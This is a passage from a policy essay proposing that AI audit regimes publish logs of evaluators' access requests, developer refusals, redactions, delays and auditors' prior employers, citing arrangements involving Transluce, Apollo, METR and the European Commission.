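Outsiders can judge whether a rule works only if they can see how often auditors ask for access and what happens next. Several 2026 proposals would help. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including denial of access. They also propose a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. In its letter, the Forum asks evaluators to disclose their access and terms. Its AEF-1 checklist from 2025 would be a convenient place to list each refusal.

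Existing agreements include parts of this. Transluce has promised to publish what it requests from OpenAI and what OpenAI declines. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. CNA reported that METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain model architecture details.

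A refusal could still stay hidden under other contracts. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company considers the refusal confidential, the public may never hear of it. OpenAI says its evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with. A rule should therefore provide that the existence, date and outcome of a request are never confidential, even if its details are.

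The European Commission has not settled these questions for embedded evaluations. It is asking experts on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report, and for how long. It is also asking whether the report should show what is missing and whether that affects the conclusions.

Under the draft rule, the public entry for each request would give:

- the developer, the auditor and the type of access requested
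- the dates of the request, the decision and the first analysis
- whether the arbiter granted, narrowed or refused the request, or missed the deadline, with a short reason
- whether the auditor considered narrower access sufficient
- any appeal, and how many days late the developer was
- any emergency access, and whether the arbiter confirmed it

If the arbiter published an entry immediately, hackers could learn that a model may have a dangerous weakness. The arbiter could instead wait until the audit ends or 60 days pass, whichever comes first, and leave out the suspected capability. The developer should be able to add a brief reply, since some refusals are justified.

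The arbiter should publish annual figures for requests, grants, refusals and missed deadlines, along with the median and longest delays. De Mooy asks for similar figures on the US government's reviews, and for a public log of waivers. The arbiter should also publish the number of audits in which nobody requested deeper access, because otherwise readers could not tell whether a year with no refusals meant that developers were generous or that auditors had stopped asking.

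The entries should also include the auditors' recent employers. Bak-Coleman found that a METR report evaluating OpenAI credited a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. That alone doesn't show bias, but if an audit team included people who had just left the developer and never asked for white-box access, a reviewer would have good reason to choose that audit for a repeat.
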